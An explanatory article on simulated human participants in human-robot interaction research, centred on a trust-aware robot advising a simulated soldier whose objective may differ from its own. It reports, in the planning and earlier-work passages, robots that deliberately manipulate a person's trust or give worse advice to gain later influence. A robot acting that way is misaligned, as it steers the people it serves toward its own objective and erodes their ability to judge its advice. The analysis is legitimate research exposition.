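# Simulated people in human-robot interaction studies, and the risk of assuming that person and robot share an objective

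## What is a simulated person, and what does it mean to give one an objective?

A simulated person is a program that stands in for a human participant in a study and follows rules the researcher has set. Researchers in human-robot interaction, the study of how people and robots work together, use simulated people to test a robot's behaviour before, or sometimes instead of, testing it with real people.

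Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2024), in *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, set up a search mission in which a soldier goes through a town building by building, looking for threats. Before each building, a robot recommends either sending for an armoured vehicle or going straight in, and the soldier decides which to do. The vehicle protects the soldier but takes time to deploy. Going straight in is quicker, but the soldier gets hurt if there is a threat inside. In the first part of the study, a program played the soldier. It chose an action at every building and then rated its trust in the robot, as a participant would. In the second part, 24 students took the soldier's place.

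The program can choose sensibly only if somebody specifies how bad an injury is compared with a delay. That comparison is its objective. The robot also needs an objective to give advice, and the two may differ.

### Why simulate a person at all

Researchers use simulated people mostly for practical reasons. *Habitat 3.0* (2023), which presents a simulator of homes that robots share with virtual people, names safety, cost, the difficulty of scaling up and the lack of standard benchmarks as obstacles to training and testing social robots on real people. Its simulator computes more than a thousand frames a second with a virtual person and a robot in the scene. In the neighbouring field of information access, Balog and Zhai (2024) argue in *User Simulation for Evaluating Information Access Systems on the Web* that nobody can exactly reproduce an experiment with real users, whereas a researcher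 can control a simulated user and run it again.

A less obvious reason to simulate people, but one that matters more here, is that the researcher knows their true objective. An experiment on real people can record what they say they prefer and what they do, but it can't reveal the formula itself, supposing that people have one. *B-Pref* (2021) gives this as its reason for using simulated humans to test preference-based reinforcement learning, in which a machine learns what to do from someone's judgements about which behaviour is better. With the true objective written down in advance, the researcher can measure exactly how well the machine served it. *B-Pref* also makes its simulated humans err on purpose, since real ones do. In the town search, simulation let Bhat and colleagues give the soldier any weighting of health against time, give the robot any other, and run every combination, whereas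 students arrive with weightings of their own.

All this makes it tempting to test only on simulated people. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) cites a review of preference-based learning from 2012 to 2024, in which Muslimani and Taylor found that researchers had validated fewer than half of the proposed algorithms on people other than themselves.

### Kinds of simulated person

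The simplest simulated person follows a script. *HARP-Bench* (Zhou, Zong and colleagues, 2026) contains 37 household tasks in which an animated figure offers the robot an object, puts an item in place or picks up something the robot needs. The script sets what happens and when. The figure has no objective and does not adapt to the robot.

An objective-maximising simulated person has a formula for scoring outcomes and picks actions that score well. A simulated person fitted to data needs no such formula. It is a statistical model that learns from recordings what people did in each situation and imitates them. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, made both kinds for a house-building game based on Minecraft. Two of their simulated players learned to finish the house for the highest score, three learned to copy recordings of five human players, and three combined the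 two methods.

Biomechanical models simulate a person's body but not their decisions. *Embodied Human Simulation for Quantitative Design and Analysis of Interactive Robotics* (Zuo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) simulates a body with 206 joints and 700 muscles wearing an exoskeleton, a frame that helps its user walk. This lets designers see muscle forces that experiments on living wearers cannot measure directly. Even this simulated body has an objective of sorts, because its controller learned to walk by maximising a weighted sum that rewards staying upright and penalises effort and departures from a recorded human gait.

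The newest way to simulate a person is with a language model. *Large Language Models as Zero-Shot Human Models for Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) used language models to predict how people would react to a robot, so that the robot could plan around the prediction. In *HODAgent* (2026), a "user agent" with a fixed persona and an ordered list of goals talks to a humanoid robot in a simulator. An objective given as a few words of instruction is easy to write, but it has no numbers to compare with those in the robot's objective.

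The simulated soldier makes its choices according to an objective, but the numbers that determine its trust come from people who took part in an earlier experiment.

### Objective, choice, inference and trust

An objective, or reward function, is a formula that scores outcomes and that an agent is assumed to try to maximise. The soldier's has two parts:

$$R = -w_h \times (\text{health lost}) - w_t \times (\text{time lost}), \qquad w_h + w_t = 1.$$

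The reward weights $w_h$ and $w_t$ set how much health and time count. Suppose that an injury removes 10 units of health, that waiting for the vehicle takes 10 units of time, and that the chance of a threat inside is 70 per cent. A soldier with a health weight of 0.7 and a time weight of 0.3 expects to lose 4.9 points by going straight in and 3 by waiting, so waiting is better. For the same building and odds, a soldier with a health weight of 0.3 and a time weight of 0.7 expects to lose 2.1 points by going straight in and 7 by waiting, so going straight in is much better.

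People do not always take the better-scoring action, so most models of this type use noisy-rational choice. The probability of an action $a$ rises with its expected reward:

$$P(a) = \frac{\exp(\kappa\, E[R(a)])}{\sum_{a'} \exp(\kappa\, E[R(a')])}$$

Here $\kappa$ is the rationality coefficient. At $\kappa = 0$ the soldier picks either option with equal probability. At $\kappa = 1$ the soldier with the health weight of 0.7 picks the vehicle about 87 per cent of the time, and at $\kappa = 3$ almost always.

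Inverse reinforcement learning reverses this reasoning and infers a person's objective from their actions. If a soldier keeps sending for the vehicle where the chance of a threat is only 30 per cent, the health weight is probably above 0.77, because at lower weights going straight in would score better. A single choice is weak evidence, since it may have been noise. The robot therefore assigns a probability to each of a range of candidate weights and updates the probabilities after every action it sees.

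The robot starts with a prior, which is its belief about the person's reward weights before it has seen them act. In a companion paper, *Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction* (2024), Bhat and colleagues tried two priors. One was uniform, with every health weight from 0 to 1 equally likely. For the other, they averaged the weights that the same method had inferred from earlier participants.

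*Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (Kalluri, 2026) uses a standard definition by Lee and See, in which trust is the attitude that an agent will help someone reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. The simulated soldier's trust is a number between 0 and 1 that rises when the robot's advice succeeds and falls when it fails. At a trust of 0.6, the soldier follows the advice six times in ten and otherwise makes its own noisy-rational choice. In line with the definition's reference to the person's goals, advice counts as a success if it did at least as well as the alternative by the *soldier's* weights, so a robot can lose trust by giving advice that is excellent by its own weights.

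### Three ways to relate the two objectives

Much of the work on trust-aware planning, in which a robot takes a person's trust into account when it chooses what to do, assumes that the person and robot share one objective and that both know it. In *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2018) had a robot arm clear bottles, a can and a wine glass from a table while a person watched and could step in. Moving a bottle, the can or the glass safely earned 1, 2 or 3 points respectively, dropping one lost 0, 4 or 9, and an intervention scored zero. Participants saw these figures before they began.

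Even when a person and a robot share an objective, the person can misjudge the robot's ability. Under the published scores, letting the robot take the glass is the better choice only if it succeeds more than three times in four. The robot in these experiments never failed, yet participants with little trust in it stopped it from touching the glass. "Mismatch" here means a gap between trust and ability, and the robot addressed it by moving the bottles first to let trust build. In a variant where the robot would probably break the glass, the computed plan was to drop bottles deliberately so that a trusting person would become wary in time. However, a participant who minded a broken glass more than the 9-point penalty implies would step in more often, and a model with fixed scores could only represent this as low trust.

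*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) treats the person's objective as the true one. It defines a game with two players, a human who knows the reward weights, θ, and a robot that does not. Both know the prior from which θ is drawn, and both receive the same payoff, calculated from the human's θ. The robot is not supposed to adopt the person's tastes as its own. If it learns that someone wants coffee in the morning, it should bring them coffee rather than start wanting coffee itself.

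Because the person and the robot share the same payoff, the person has a reason to teach the robot. The paper shows this with an example in which they make paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1. The person makes two items while the robot watches. The robot then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each.

Suppose that θ is 0.49, so staples are slightly better. A person who thinks only of their own turn makes two staples, worth 1.02, rather than one of each, worth 1. A robot that expects this behaviour learns only that θ is below a half. If its prior was uniform, its average estimate of θ is now 0.25, and it makes 90 staples, which are worth 45.9 to the person. If the person had made one of each, the robot would have made fifty of each, worth 50. The person would have lost 0.02 on their own turn and gained 4.1 on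 the robot's. In the best joint solution, the person makes one of each when θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, roughly 0.45 to 0.55.

In this framework, a mismatch is an error because θ has a correct value and the robot's estimate differs from it. The resulting loss is called regret, which is the reward the robot would have collected had it known θ, minus the reward it did collect. In the example, the regret is 4.1.

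The error does not always shrink as the robot watches. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) describes a person and a robot who build one of two shapes out of blocks. For the shape the person wants, the next block has to go at the side, while for the other shape, the side and the top are equally good. A block at the side therefore favors the wanted shape by only two to one. If the robot initially gives that shape a probability of 0.3, the block raises it to 0.46, and the robot completes the wrong shape. When the initial probability is below one third, the person can do nothing at that point to prevent this. It does not help if the robot assumes the person is more rational, but it does help if the robot expects people to choose their actions partly to communicate.

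Problems of this kind are now called assistance games, and they are hard to solve even in theory. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a repeated version in which the person observes a hidden state of the world and the assistant sees only the person's actions. Its efficient algorithms approach at least 1 − 1/e, about 63 per cent, of what the best joint plan would achieve, and the paper proves that achieving a better guarantee is computationally intractable.

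The town search fits neither pattern. Bhat and colleagues write that in their case "there is no true reward function". The robot has the weights its designer gave it, the soldier has others, and a difference between them does not mean anyone has made a mistake. They add that nobody knows whether a person's own weights are the best ones for the team's task. Mismatch in this setting is the distance between the two sets of weights, and researchers have to examine trust and team performance to find out whether it does any harm. Measuring performance also requires choosing whose weights to use. In the experiment with students, Bhat and colleagues scored each mission by the preference the participant had stated beforehand; a commander in more of a hurry could score the same missions differently.

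The person's weights can differ from the robot's without the robot knowing it, and Bhat and colleagues compare three robots that handle this differently. The adaptive learner infers the person's weights and plans by them. This is close to cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, except that the soldier in the behaviour model does not try to teach the robot. The non-adaptive learner also infers the person's weights, but uses them only to predict the person and plans by its own. The non-learner assumes that the person's weights equal its own, so when a soldier rejects its advice, its model can explain this only as low trust or a random slip. It also counts its advice as a success whenever the result was good by its own weights, so it can expect trust to rise at a building where the soldier's trust falls.

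## How does a simulated person with a known objective work, step by step?

In the 2024 simulation by Bhat and colleagues, a drone scans each building and reports a threat level, the probability that there is a threat inside. The robot then gives its advice. The soldier acts, finds out whether there was a threat, and rates their trust. The robot then revises its estimates of the soldier, and the team moves on.

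### The buildings and their costs

The task is based on an earlier simulation in *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction* (Guo, Shi and Yang, 2021), in which a robot scanned each site and advised its human partner whether to put on heavy protective gear. The health lost and time spent at a site depended on both whether the person wore the gear and whether there was a threat. For example, searching an empty site took 250 units of time with the gear and 30 without it.

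Bhat and colleagues cut the costs down to two numbers. Going in unprotected when there is a threat costs 10 units of health, and sending for the vehicle costs 10 units of time whether or not there is a threat. Nothing else costs anything. With the soldier's reward weights for health and time, $w_h$ and $w_t$, the rewards are:

$$R(\text{go in}) = \begin{cases} -10\,w_h & \text{if there is a threat} \\ 0 & \text{if there is none} \end{cases} \qquad\qquad R(\text{vehicle}) = -10\,w_t$$

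If the threat level is $q$, going in has an expected cost of $10\,q\,w_h$. Since the weights sum to 1, the vehicle is better when $w_h$ exceeds $1/(1+q)$. That threshold is 0.91 at a threat level of 0.1 and 0.53 at a threat level of 0.9. It never drops below 0.5, so a soldier who gives health a weight of less than 0.5 should never send for the vehicle, whatever the drone reports. Soldiers with weights of 0.1 and 0.4 differ only in how often they send for the vehicle by mistake. A robot would find it hard to tell them apart, but would have little need to, because the same advice suits both.

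The researcher sets a prior probability of a threat, $d$, for the whole town, and the program uses it to decide at random whether each building contains one. The program then draws the drone's reading for each building from one of two distributions, which peak at 0.1 for buildings without a threat and 0.9 for buildings with one. The share of buildings with a reading of 0.9 that contain a threat is not necessarily nine in ten, because it also depends on $d$ and on how widely the readings spread. The soldier and the robot still treat the reading as the probability of a threat.

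### How trust rises and falls

The trust rule comes from Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*. It represents trust as a Beta distribution, a curve over the numbers from 0 to 1 whose shape depends on two positive numbers, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Here $\alpha$ stands for the good experience a person has accumulated with the robot and $\beta$ for the bad. The mean of the distribution is the predicted trust:

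$$\hat t = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha + \beta}$$

After each building, a success adds $v_s$ to $\alpha$ and a failure adds $v_f$ to $\beta$. Bhat and colleagues took the four trust parameters from earlier participants: the starting values $\alpha_0$ and $\beta_0$, and the increments $v_s$ and $v_f$.

If the four parameters are 6, 4, 1 and 2, mean trust starts at 0.6. One success raises it to 7/11, or 0.64, and one failure lowers it to 6/12, or 0.5. Guo and Yang wanted this asymmetry because failures had usually affected trust more than successes did in earlier experiments. Trust had also settled down with experience in those experiments, and the rule reproduces this because it adds each new event to a growing total. For example, a soldier with an $\alpha$ of 60 and a $\beta$ of 40 also has a mean trust of 0.6, but a failure lowers it only to 0.59.

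If a proportion $r$ of the robot's advice succeeds, trust eventually settles at

$$\frac{r\,v_s}{r\,v_s + (1-r)\,v_f}.$$

This formula doesn't include the starting values, so the effect of first impressions fades over time. With increments of 1 for a success and 2 for a failure, trust in a robot that succeeds 80 per cent of the time settles at 0.67. Guo and Yang tested the rule on trust ratings from 39 people who had worked with four imperfect drones, and its predictions had a root-mean-square error of 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1.

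When the simulated soldier reports their trust, the program draws a number from the distribution instead of giving the mean. The standard deviation is about 0.15 when $\alpha$ is 6 and $\beta$ is 4, so two soldiers with identical histories could easily report 0.5 and 0.7.

The rule also needs a definition of success. For Guo, Shi and Yang, advice succeeded if it matched what was inside: gear for a threat, no gear for an empty site. Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2022), in *Clustering Trust Dynamics in a Human-Robot Sequential Decision-Making Task*, replaced this with the rule that the 2024 study kept, which compares the soldier's rewards for the two actions once the soldier has seen what was inside:

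$$\text{success} \iff R^{\text{soldier}}(\text{advised action}) \ge R^{\text{soldier}}(\text{other action})$$

In the 2022 experiment, 45 people searched an earlier version of the town. The trust rule with this definition predicted their ratings with an error of 0.127.

The definition does not include the soldier's own action, so a soldier who ignores bad advice and stays safe still counts the advice as a failure. The definition also uses the outcome rather than the odds, although the soldier chooses by the odds. Bad luck can therefore make the soldier trust the robot less, even when its advice was sensible at the time.

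With both penalties set to 10, the new definition differs from the old one only for some soldiers. If the building is empty, going in was the right advice for almost anyone. If there is a threat, the penalty is $10\,w_h$ for going in and $10\,w_t$ for using the vehicle. A soldier with a health weight above 0.5 therefore counts advice to use the vehicle as a success, as Guo, Shi and Yang would have done. A soldier with a health weight below 0.5 counts advice to go in as a success every time, even after being injured.

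### Following or overriding the advice

Bhat and colleagues call their behaviour model "bounded rationality disuse". In this field, disuse means ignoring automation that one does not trust. Guo, Shi and Yang simulated a "reverse psychology" model, in which a distrustful person does the opposite of what the robot advises, and a disuse model, in which a person who ignored the robot put on the gear with a probability equal to the danger level in an earlier intelligence report. The person in the disuse model had no objective. Bhat and colleagues gave the soldier one by replacing this probability rule with a noisy-rational choice.

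Let $t$ be the soldier's trust and $p$ the probability that a noisy-rational soldier would pick the advised action without any advice. Then

$$P(\text{follow}) = t + (1-t)\,p, \qquad P(\text{override}) = (1-t)(1-p).$$

At a trust of 0.6, the soldier complies more than 60 per cent of the time, because their own judgement sometimes agrees with the advice. Even a soldier with no trust follows advice they agree with.

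*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) derives the exponential formula behind $p$, given in the previous section, as the maximum-entropy distribution, roughly the one that assumes least, for a person whose choices are on average within some margin of the best. The paper also interprets many kinds of human behaviour, from demonstrating a task to switching a robot off, as a choice from a set of options. The researcher often has to guess what the options were, and a wrong guess can lead to a wrong inference. In the town search there are only two options, and both are known. The problem there is that a soldier who follows advice out of trust is not comparing rewards at all.

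### One building, worked by hand

This example uses the last building of a mission, where the robot has no later buildings to plan for. The drone reports a threat level of 0.9. The soldier has a health weight of 0.7, a current trust of 0.6, and the trust parameters above. The robot has a health weight of 0.5. The rationality coefficient is 1, as in the study.

Under the robot's weights, going in has an expected cost of 0.5 × 0.9 × 10 = 4.5 and using the vehicle has a cost of 0.5 × 10 = 5, so the robot advises going in.

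By the soldier's weights, going in has an expected cost of 6.3 and the vehicle costs 3. The difference is 3.3, so a soldier relying on their own judgement sends for the vehicle with probability

$$\frac{e^{3.3}}{1 + e^{3.3}} \approx 0.964.$$

The soldier relies on their own judgement four times in ten, so the probability of an override is 0.4 × 0.964, or about 0.39. The probability that the soldier goes in as advised is about 0.61.

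Now suppose there is a threat inside. The soldier loses 7 points by going in or 3 by using the vehicle. The advice has failed, so $\beta$ rises from 4 to 6 and mean trust falls from 0.6 to 0.5, whether the soldier was hurt or was safe in the vehicle.

A non-learner would get this update wrong. Its own weights give both actions a 5-point penalty once a threat has turned up. A tie counts as a success, so the non-learner would add 1 to $\alpha$ and calculate that trust had *risen* to 0.64.

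### What the robot learns from the soldier's choice

The robot updates its belief about the soldier's health weight with Bayes' rule, as Ramachandran and Amir proposed in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. If $b(w)$ is the robot's belief in a candidate weight $w$ before it sees the action, its belief afterwards is

$$b'(w) \propto P(\text{action} \mid w,\ \text{advice},\ t)\; b(w),$$

where the probability of the action comes from the behaviour model.

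To keep the arithmetic short, suppose the robot considers only two candidate health weights, 0.3 and 0.7, and initially assigns them equal probability. A soldier with a health weight of 0.3 would expect to lose 2.7 points by going in and 7 by using the vehicle, and would send for the vehicle unprompted only 1.3 per cent of the time.

| Soldier's response to "go in" | Probability if the weight is 0.3 | Probability if the weight is 0.7 | Belief in 0.7 afterwards |
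|---|---|---|---|
| Overrides | 0.005 | 0.386 | 0.99 |
| Follows | 0.995 | 0.614 | 0.38 |

One override raises the belief from 0.50 almost to 1, while complying once lowers it only to 0.38. At the same threat level and trust, the soldier would have to comply about nine times to cancel the effect of one override.

The difference arises because compliance has two possible causes. A soldier who goes in may want to save time or may trust the robot, and trust would lead a soldier of either type to go in. An override can come only from the soldier's own judgement. In the ratio of the two override probabilities, the factor for distrust, $1 - t$, cancels out, which leaves 0.964 against 0.013, or 72 to 1. That ratio is the same at any level of trust, although a trusting soldier overrides less often. The evidence from compliance weakens as trust rises, favouring the lower weight by 1.6 to 1 at a trust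 of 0.6 and by only 1.1 to 1 at 0.9. At complete trust, a soldier of either type would always comply, so the robot would learn nothing about their objective.

Before the soldier acts, the robot puts the probability of an override at only about one in five. An override would raise the robot's belief a lot, while no override would lower it slightly. Weighted by their probabilities, these changes average out to the belief it started with, so the belief cannot drift upwards merely because overrides are so informative.

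Bhat and colleagues' adaptive robot began with a uniform prior, which gives a similar pattern. At this building, its mean estimate would rise from 0.50 to about 0.75 after an override and fall to about 0.44 after compliance.

How much we can learn from an override also depends on the rationality coefficient. The choice formula multiplies this coefficient by the cost, so a coefficient of 1 means little unless one knows the units of cost. If the study had scored an injury and a delay at 1 point each instead of 10 and kept the coefficient at 1, the same override would have raised the belief in 0.7 from 0.50 to only 0.60. The near-certainty in the table comes from assuming that the soldier very rarely makes a mistake when this much is at stake.

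Doing nothing can be more informative under another model of when people intervene. *MILE* (Korkmaz and Bıyık, 2025) describes a person who watches a robot work and can take over at any moment. The person is more likely to intervene when the advantage of their own action over the one they expect from the robot is large relative to the effort of intervening. The robot can therefore treat each moment without an intervention as evidence that its behaviour was good enough. The simulated soldier does not make this comparison when trust determines the choice.

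After each update, the robot uses the mean of its belief as its estimate of the soldier's weight. Ramachandran and Amir give two reasons for using the mean. It minimises the expected squared error, and a plan that is best for the average reward function also has the smallest expected loss over the whole belief. The mean is less suitable for predicting what the soldier will do. If the two candidate weights, 0.3 and 0.7, are equally likely, the mean is 0.5, and a soldier with that weight would override the advice 15 per cent of the time. Averaging the predictions for the two candidates instead gives 20 per cent.

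### How the robot plans ahead

At every building except the last, the robot has to consider what its advice will do to trust, because trust affects whether the soldier listens later on. It does this by value iteration, a method that works backwards from the end of the mission. For the last building, the robot calculates the best advice at each possible level of trust. It then moves back one building at a time, adding the value of the trust that each piece of advice is likely to leave behind:

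$$Q_i(s, a) = E[R^{\text{robot}}_i(a)] + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a)\, V_{i+1}(s'), \qquad V_i(s) = \max_a Q_i(s, a)$$

Here $s$ is the state of the soldier's trust, $a$ is the advice, and $s'$ is that state afterwards. $V$ is the value of the best plan from that point on, and the discount factor $\gamma$ can make later rewards count for less. The calculation stays small because trust depends on the number of successes and failures, not their order. For a soldier with known trust parameters, there are only 40 possible states before the fortieth building.

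The first term is an expectation over what the soldier might do, because the robot can only advise. Under this behaviour model, advising an action instead of its alternative raises the probability that the soldier takes it by exactly $t$. In the worked example, the robot rates going in 0.5 points above the vehicle option, so at a trust of $t = 0.6$, advising the soldier to go in is worth 0.3 points more than advising the vehicle.

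Later buildings can change the robot's advice at the current one. Suppose the robot has learned the soldier's weight and trust parameters but still plans by its own weights, as the non-adaptive learner does. Suppose also that it knows each later building has a threat level of 0.5 and does not discount the future. At those buildings, the robot prefers going in and the soldier slightly prefers the vehicle. With one later building, the robot still advises going in at the current one, but the advantage of that advice falls from 0.30 points to 0.13. With two, recommending the vehicle at the current building is better by about 0.02 points, because the soldier will probably count that advice as a success and the robot can use the extra trust later to get the soldier to go in.

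A non-learner with the same weights would not do this, because it assumes that the soldier also has a health weight of 0.5 and so expects that advice to go in will succeed whatever they find. Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2023), in *Effect of Adapting to Human Preferences on Trust in Human-Robot Teaming*, expected this kind of difference because the non-learner and the non-adaptive learner plan by the same weights but predict different behaviour, so they may give different advice.

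The 2022 version of the robot also received a bonus for gaining trust, and this bonus shrank as the mission went on. Guo, Shi and Yang had introduced such a bonus because, with the reverse-psychology model, their robot deliberately manipulated the person's trust. Bhat and colleagues dropped it in 2023, arguing that their new behaviour model prevents this manipulation as long as the person and the robot have the same objective. In the example with two buildings to come, their objectives differ, and the robot gives advice that it scores as worse to have more influence later.

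### What each of them knows

| | Simulated soldier | Robot |
|---|---|---|
| Drone's reading for the current building | Knows it | Knows it |
| Whether there is a threat inside | Finds out after acting | Finds out after the soldier acts |
| Prior information about threats across the town | Hidden | Knows it |
| Costs of an injury and a delay | Knows them | Knows them |
| Soldier's reward weights | Acts on them | Hidden; infers them from actions |
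| Soldier's trust parameters | Built in | Hidden; estimates them from trust ratings |
| Soldier's behaviour model | Built in | Knows it |
| Robot's reward weights | Hidden | Knows them |

Bhat and colleagues include the robot's private information about the town in their companion paper's task description, and write that it makes the soldier and the drone depend on each other. If the robot had no private information, a soldier who can see the drone's reading and knows their own weights would gain nothing from advice.

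The soldier does not know the robot's objective and cannot work it out. A real person might notice after a few buildings that the robot prioritizes speed, and allow for that, but the simulated soldier only records another failure and trusts the robot a little less. The soldier also does not plan ahead, and considers only the current building when making each choice.

The robot's main advantage is that it knows the soldier's behaviour model. Bhat and colleagues list only the trust parameters and the reward weights as unknown to it. The robot interprets an override with the same equations that produced it, which makes the simulation a same-model test. Korkmaz and Bıyık's simulations are also same-model tests, since their simulated humans decide when to step in using the same intervention model that the robot learns with.

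## What happens in simulation when the robot assumes the person wants what it wants?

The robot in the town search needs reward weights for four things: judging whether its last advice succeeded by the soldier's standards, estimating the soldier's trust, predicting whether the soldier will follow the next advice, and planning what to advise. The three strategies that Bhat and colleagues define differ in whose weights the robot uses for each:

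| Use of the weights | Non-learner | Non-adaptive learner | Adaptive learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging success | Robot's own | Learned from the soldier | Learned from the soldier |
| Estimating trust | Robot's own | Learned from the soldier | Learned from the soldier |
| Predicting behaviour | Robot's own | Learned from the soldier | Learned from the soldier |
| Planning | Robot's own | Robot's own | Learned from the soldier |

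An error at the top of the table leads to errors all the way down. If a non-learner wrongly records a success, it will overestimate the soldier's trust and therefore how readily the soldier will comply, and it will plan on that basis. The non-adaptive learner avoids these errors, but it uses its better model of the soldier to pursue its own objective.

A wrong assumption about the person can reduce team performance in other tasks too. In an experiment reported in *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025), researchers trained one robot policy for risk-averse partners and another for risk-seeking ones, then paired each with partners of both kinds. To make real participants cautious or bold, the researchers told them to expect either a high chance of a large penalty or a low chance of a small one. Both in simulation and with people, teams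 earned less reward and completed fewer tasks when the robot's policy had been trained for the other kind of partner.

### The simulated results

Bhat and colleagues ran missions with many combinations of the soldier's and the robot's health weights, and recorded the soldier's trust at the end of each mission. They did this for two towns, one where each building had a 0.3 chance of containing a threat and one where the chance was 0.7. Below, "threat level" means a town's per-building chance of a threat, and "reading" means the drone's report on a single building.

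Final trust formed four regions, depending on the two weights. It could get very low when a risk-averse soldier had a risk-taking robot, or the other way round. The gap in trust between matched and mismatched pairs was wider at the threat level of 0.7.

They then fixed a pair of weights from each region and varied the threat level. Trust grew when the weights roughly matched. Otherwise, it stayed high when threats were rare but fell as they became common. But when the soldier and the robot were both extremely risk-averse, trust was generally very low even though their weights matched.

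Finally, they compared an adaptive robot with one whose health weight stayed at 0.5. The adaptive robot started from a uniform prior, which has a mean of 0.5, so the two robots began alike. For soldiers with a health weight below 0.5, there was no clear difference between the robots. Soldiers with a higher weight lost trust in the fixed robot, and more so as the threat level rose, but they kept their trust in the adaptive robot at every threat level.

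Bhat and colleagues call the fixed robot "non-adaptive" but don't say whether it learned the soldier's weights for prediction. They compared the non-learner with the non-adaptive learner only in their experiments on people.

### Deriving the pattern by hand

Simple arithmetic reproduces most of these results if we assume that the robot doesn't plan ahead and gives whichever advice scores best at the current building.

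The vehicle scores better only for health weights above $1/(1+q)$, where $q$ is the reading, so a robot with a health weight of 0.5 never recommends it.

Because the researchers set the cost of an injury and the cost of a delay at 10 units each, a robot with a health weight of 0.5 says "go in" at every building. If an injury cost 20, the same robot would advise the vehicle at any reading above 0.5. A weight of 0.5 looks neutral to a designer who knows nothing about the soldier, which is why Bhat and colleagues used the uniform prior to set the fixed robots' weights in their 2023 experiment. The robot in the earlier simulation by Guo and colleagues had different costs and weights, and on a single site it would have advised protective gear at any threat level above about 0.47. A robot in the newer town would need a health weight of 0.68 to switch at that point.

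A soldier with a health weight below 0.5 counts every "go in" as a success, while one with a higher weight counts it as a failure whenever a threat appears.

To convert these verdicts into trust, we can borrow the trust parameters that Guo and colleagues used: $\alpha$ starts at 100 and $\beta$ at 50, a success adds 10 to $\alpha$, and a failure adds 20 to $\beta$. Mean trust therefore starts at 0.67. Suppose there are 40 buildings, as in the later experiments on people. For the soldier below 0.5, all 40 recommendations succeed:

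$$\hat t = \frac{100 + 40 \times 10}{100 + 40 \times 10 + 50} = \frac{500}{550} \approx 0.91$$

For the soldier above 0.5, a threat level of $d$ means about $40d$ failures and $40(1-d)$ successes:

$$\hat t = \frac{100 + 400(1-d)}{150 + 400(1-d) + 800d} = \frac{500 - 400d}{550 + 400d}$$

Final trust comes to 0.57 at a threat level of 0.3 and 0.27 at 0.7. Bhat and colleagues took their trust parameters from earlier participants, so their figures would differ, but with any positive parameters the soldier above 0.5 ends up with less trust as threats become more common.

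The person's initial trust makes much less difference. Guo and colleagues also simulated a person who starts with an $\alpha$ of 50 and a $\beta$ of 100, which gives a trust of 0.33. The final figures are then 0.82 for the soldier below 0.5 and 0.20 for the soldier above 0.5 at the higher threat level.

The fall in trust protects the soldier. When the reading is 0.9, a soldier with a health weight of 0.7 should take the vehicle and lose 3 points, but the robot tells them to go in, for an expected loss of 6.3. At a trust of 0.67, the soldier loses 5.2 points on average at such a building. At a trust of 0.27, they ignore the robot more often and lose only 4.0. Low trust is the right response to advice that serves someone else's objective, so a simulation that reports only trust cannot show how much the mismatch harmed the soldier.

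### What the non-learner calculates

A non-learner with a health weight of 0.5 uses its own weights to score the advice to "go in". It scores this advice as a tie when there is a threat and as the better choice when there is none. Both count as successes, so it records 40 successes out of 40, regardless of the soldier or the number of threats. Without trust reports, it would calculate that trust had risen from 0.67 to 0.91, even though the trust of a soldier with a health weight above 0.5 had fallen to 0.27 at the higher threat level.

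Planning ahead would not help this robot, because it expects "go in" to gain trust every time. The hand calculation therefore gives this robot's advice exactly, but not the advice of a non-adaptive learner, which may sometimes recommend the vehicle to protect its influence.

In the simulation, the soldier reports their trust after every building, and the robot refits the four trust parameters to the reports, as in Bhat and colleagues' 2022 study. This corrects the non-learner's estimate of the soldier's trust, but not its explanation for that level of trust. Its record contains only successes, which can never lower trust under the trust rule. If the reports fall, its best fit is a flat line near their average, with successes having almost no effect. It also can't estimate the effect of a failure, because it has never recorded one. It would correctly estimate that the soldier's trust was low,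 but couldn't work out which advice might raise it.

Whether a non-learner at exactly 0.5 misses its failures depends on how success is defined. The 2022 study described advice as successful only if its reward was greater than that of the alternative, while under the 2024 rule an equal reward also counts. Under the earlier wording, this non-learner would record a failure at every threat. Its trust estimate would then be right for soldiers above 0.5 and far too low for those below. A non-learner at 0.4 would miss its failures under either rule.

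### Other combinations of weights

The same method works for other robots if we simplify the drone's readings so that every building with a threat gives exactly 0.9 and every building without one gives 0.1.

| Robot's health weight | Its advice | Final trust, soldier below 0.5 (threat level 0.3 / 0.7) | Final trust, soldier above 0.5 (threat level 0.3 / 0.7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.53 | Always go in | 0.91 / 0.91 | 0.57 / 0.27 |
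| 0.53 to 0.91 | Vehicle only at a reading of 0.9 | 0.57 / 0.27 | 0.91 / 0.91 |
| Above 0.91 | Always the vehicle | 0.11 / 0.11 | 0.27 / 0.57 |

The top two rows form four blocks, with high trust on one diagonal and lower trust on the other, much like the four regions in the simulation. The bottom row contains the extremely cautious robots.

The size of the difference between the two weights is a poor guide to trust. When the robot's weight is 0.6 and the soldier's is 0.9, the soldier's trust still ends at 0.91. When both weights are 0.52, trust ends at 0.27 in the more dangerous town, because the robot always advises going in and the soldier counts every threat as a failure. Bhat and colleagues also note that trust can be lower at the boundaries of the regions even when the weights match. A robot designer therefore needs only a rough estimate of the soldier's weight, unless the estimate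 falls on the wrong side of a boundary.

It also explains why the adaptive robot does so well. At first the robot advises going in everywhere, like the fixed robot. A soldier with a health weight of 0.7 and a trust of 0.67 overrides this advice about one time in three when the reading is 0.9. A single override raises the robot's estimate to about 0.75, and from then on it advises using the vehicle whenever the reading is above a third. On average, the soldier has met about three threats by then. If all the later advice succeeds, the mission ends with 3 failures, 37 successes and a trust of 0.81. The threat level hardly changes this result, because the robot usually learns what it needs from the first few threats, however many follow.

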